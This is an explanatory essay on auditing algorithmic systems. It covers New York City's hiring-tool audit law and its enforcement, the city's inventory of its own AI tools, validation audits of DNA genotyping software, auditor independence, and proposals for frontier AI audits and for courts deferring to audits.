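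The audit also does not have to measure accuracy or validity, meaning whether the scores predict who will do the job well. A tool that scored applicants at random would do very well on impact ratios. The audit does not have to cover disability, age or pregnancy, or the recruiter's decision after seeing the score. A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool treats equally qualified candidates differently, since the groups' qualifications may differ. Paired applications test that more directly, but the law does not require them.

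### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a résumé score more weight than a test or an interview therefore needs an audit, while one that weighs all three equally does not, even if both use the same scorer. Each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered.

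*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how this discretion affects what employers make public. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and follow-up checks found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, with 11 employers having both.

We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. With 18 published audits, the publication rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, and 9% if 200 did. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.

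Of the 26 employers that replied when asked, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

The definition also rests on the assumption that a score matters less when people weigh it against other things. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people were free to ignore biased recommendations but largely followed them. An employer whose recruiters behave this way could honestly describe the score as one factor among several and skip the audit, even though the score influences nearly every choice.

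Employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. The penalty for withholding them is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. In a companion interview study that Wright and colleagues cite, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, for reasons Wright and colleagues could not establish.

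The law was also meant to help applicants choose where to apply. But the students often couldn't find the documents even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and the reports they did find explained little. An applicant who learns that a tool's ratio is 0.85 still doesn't know whether the employer's human recruiters are fairer. The employer also doesn't have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires one.

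Even so, the law may have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Avoiding the tools reduces the bias they introduce, but overall discrimination falls only if whatever replaces them is less biased.

### What the published audits contain

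For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Three firms produced more than half of the reports.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low, but that figure is not directly comparable because it counts ratios rather than audits. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a few low ratios could be spread across many reports. The later collection was also much larger.

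Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants who say they are Black, a rate of 30%, and the group with the highest rate is selected 32% of the time. The impact ratio is 30% divided by 32%, or 0.94. Another 100 applicants left the question blank. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate would be 60 out of 300, or 20%, and the ratio would be 0.63.

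Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to each group in turn and calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. They recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated applicants with unknown demographics. In the example, if the tool had selected 30 of the 100, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.63 to 0.69.

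The data often came from outside the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but a reader can't tell how the tool performed at any one of these companies.

Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, and such scores will tend to show equal treatment whatever the real tool does.

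Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, a rule meant to avoid unreliable estimates from small samples. In the earlier study, this removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. When a group is left out, the published comparison can't show whether the tool treats its applicants badly.

Some reports were careless. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits did not give it.

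Some companies still advertised their audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had given a fail.

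### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP found one case of non-compliance in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material.

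Timko and Schmidt give the same figures in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* and say the problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue audits with matching results.

The 17 are potential violations, so the figure does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. It also doesn't give a rate for employers in general, because DCWP took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, which left out those that had published none.

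DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those other employers, but the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The staff also found that DCWP had hardly used its formal review procedure or the city's technology experts.

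DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most test complaints did not reach DCWP and a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations no one had complained about, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

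DLA Piper thought stricter enforcement might follow, possibly with more investigations and higher penalties. Neither of the two accounts names an employer that has paid a fine. In August, a legal overview by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still highlighted the enforcement gaps. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

According to Cunningham and Witt, Illinois amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to disclose that they use it. New York City's audit law, by contrast, requires employers to measure a disparity but not to reduce it.

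### The city's own AI tools

In 2023, the New York State Comptroller criticised how New York City governed AI at a sample of its agencies, including the police and the Administration for Children's Services. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on a follow-up, which found that the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations by April 2026.

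The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. It also had no formal process for handling the public's concerns. The city's technology office pointed out that its March report had listed a record number of tools. The longer list is progress, but it may reflect better reporting, greater use of AI or both.

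To examine a random sample of the city's tools, an auditor needs a full list of them. If agencies leave out tools they consider minor or would prefer not to discuss, even excellent audits of the listed tools will miss them. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was due to exist by June 2026, is supposed to assess the tools and handle complaints. When City & State reported on it, City Hall had set aside six positions for the office but had announced little else.

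### DNA software: complying without setting limits

New York's hiring audits have a narrow purpose, and a better standard might produce better audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ambitious standard, for software that helps produce evidence in criminal trials.

A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people. *Probabilistic genotyping software* compares this mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results would be 1,000 times as probable if the suspect had contributed to the mixture as they would be if an unknown person had instead. The result depends partly on human judgement, because an analyst must first estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample.

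A US laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these tests, which Jin and colleagues treat as audits. The tests are meant to establish which kinds of sample the laboratory can analyse reliably. For example, the software might work well on two-person mixtures but not on five-person mixtures that include relatives.

Jin and colleagues examined five audits of STRmix, a leading program, by laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. All five audits could count as compliant on a permissive reading of the standard, but no laboratory used the errors it found to limit the kinds of sample it would analyse. The table shows how the standard's wording allowed this.

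| What the standard is meant to achieve | What it requires | What an audit could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Test the analyst and the software together | Evaluate the user's inputs and, separately, "address" accuracy | Give the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst would have to estimate |
| Judge results against criteria set in advance | "Address" accuracy and related measures | Describe the results as expected without having said what would be unacceptable |
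| Test enough samples | Perform "sufficient" studies | Check the consistency of repeated runs on a single four-person mixture |
| Set limits on use | No explicit duty to state the limits | Report wrong results and advise analysts to be careful |

The first gap matters because analysts often estimate the number of contributors wrongly. In one of the New York audits, they underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of these mixtures produced results that wrongly pointed away from a true contributor. An audit that supplies the correct number measures how well the software works when the analyst gets the number right. New York's laboratory also wrote that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but it did not test how often analysts do.

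In the Maryland audit's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a mixture and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, but the audit did not specify what rate would have counted as a failure. Those rates might be acceptable, though a defence lawyer may disagree with the laboratory about how many false positives are too many.

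Limits on use can affect whether a court admits results. Judges in at least two federal cases excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. This argument is harder for the defence to make if the laboratory never states a range. Another federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. A vague standard could therefore leave a defendant worse off than no standard, if the judge takes compliance as a sign of quality.

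The five audits are a small sample of the roughly 100 that Jin and colleagues estimate exist. Only the Maryland report claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others were older than the standard. The study therefore shows what the standard's wording permits, not how accreditation bodies apply it or how often the software is wrong. Older audits could pass, which suggests that the standard demanded little change. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, set minimum tests and require the intermediate steps. For example, a laboratory would have to state which samples it intends to analyse, so that others could judge whether it had tested the right ones.

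### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company, but still has reason to want its business again next year. An employer that expects a bad result can look for an auditor whose methods are more likely to produce a good one. This is easier when the rules leave a lot open. Cen and Alur note that Local Law 144 lets the auditor, or whoever sets the standards, decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

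The DNA audits show a closer relationship. A memo in the Colorado report says that the software's developer submitted the summary and data files for the audit. If the developer's staff also ran the tests, then even without a conflict of interest, the results may not show how the laboratory's own analysts would perform.

Payment by the audited company doesn't make an audit worthless, and companies have long paid for audits of their accounts. Someone also has to cover the cost, and a company can give its chosen auditor access that an outsider would struggle to get. But the payment creates a pressure that other rules have to counter. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four measures:

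- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the company.
- Standard terms of engagement prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, first wait for a cooling-off period.
- Researchers and policymakers urgently look for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

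When staff from the New York Comptroller's office reviewed the same 32 companies' audits as DCWP, they found far more problems than DCWP had. DCWP had neither chosen nor paid them, but one comparison can't prove that their independence was the reason, because they may also have spent more time or used stricter criteria. Public auditors also have limits, including small budgets and, in this case, no power to make DCWP investigate their findings.

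### From a general-purpose model to a particular use

Many deployers now build their tools on a general-purpose language model from another company. Auditors of that model can check some things for all of them, such as whether the provider protects users' data and whether its statements about safety testing are true. A benefits agency could hardly do this itself.

Such an audit provides much less information about how often Dana's agency wrongly refuses people, because the agency's error rate depends on its instructions to the model, the quality of its scanned files and what caseworkers do with the summaries. Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions showed that audit findings from one set-up may not hold for the same model in another.

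Brundage and colleagues warn against a related mistake, which they call an *abstraction error*, of testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. They apply it to AI companies, where a model can pass its tests while the company fails to protect it from theft. The same reasoning applies to deployers. If the model is known to leave facts out of summaries, the agency should expect omissions and test for them. It should test even if the audit found no such tendency, because its sixty-page files may differ from anything the auditor used.

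An audit of the model can still make the agency's own audit cheaper, because the agency could rely on the model audit for security and spend its budget on comparing summaries with original documents. To do this safely, the agency has to know which version the auditor tested and under what conditions the conclusions hold. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state these conditions and to lapse automatically when the conditions are no longer met.

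### The strongest case for auditing

Audits have exposed serious errors that the people handling individual cases had not stopped. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the hospital algorithm was in effect an outside audit, and it led to a new prediction target that removed most of the disparity they had measured. Michigan's state auditor found that the unemployment agency had not properly notified people that they were accused of fraud. Even the weak audits under Local Law 144 revealed many impact ratios below 0.8, which applicants could not have calculated themselves.

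Weak audits can still be a useful first step. Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues think the law may push employers to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Gerchick and colleagues used the published reports to identify specific fixes, including a central public register, a standard format, permanent copies of old audits and a requirement to register an audit before using a tool. On this view, it makes sense to fix a bad audit law, because without any audits the same disparities would remain and fewer people would know about them.

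The objection is that a bad audit may do more harm than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems. Whether it does depends on what passing allows the organisation to do. A pass that the organisation only posts on its website may mislead a few readers, but an audit needs to be much more reliable if passing it protects a company or agency in court. Two proposals from 2026 would give audits more weight, and both try to improve them first.

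Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The auditors would see confidential material, such as model internals and governance records, and could interview staff. Each report would state one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor would rely more on what the company says, and could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

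Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels not yet feasible, so for now no audit could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as the starting point for most developers. They also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the number of auditors may have to grow too fast to maintain their quality. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and might gain business from the proposal. The audits would cover companies' safety and security practices, so most errors in a particular benefits office would fall outside their scope.

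Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, considers how courts should review government decisions made with AI. US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". When someone challenges an agency's decision, a court usually examines the agency's record and reasons. Caputo argues that this works badly for AI because an agency can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its output. Under Caputo's *deference to audit*, the court would instead ask whether the agency had properly audited the system for quality, fairness and accuracy. If it had, the court would be more willing to accept the result.

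An agency would keep a dossier on each important system, covering its data, tests, errors, changes and vendor. The dossier would record whether a person reviews every output and whether reviewers actually use their discretion. Dana's agency, for instance, would have to disclose that its caseworkers almost never depart from the suggested outcome. If an update substantially changed who receives benefits or which evidence counts, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. One audit could support many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not rise with every case.

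Caputo says the scheme would need testing, monitoring and legal safeguards suited to each field, and that vendors' trade secrets may leave gaps in the dossier. The DNA audits suggest a further danger, that judges who can't assess the software may not be able to assess an audit of it either, and may accept compliance with a vague standard as proof that the system works. Agencies that chose an easy audit would then benefit from the judges' deference.

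Even a demanding audit describes the system as a whole, not the case in front of the court. If an audit correctly shows that 97% of an agency's refusals are right, 300 of every 10,000 refusals are still wrong. A judge could reasonably accept the audit as evidence that the agency may use the system, but would still have to read the rheumatologist's letter to decide whether Dana qualifies.
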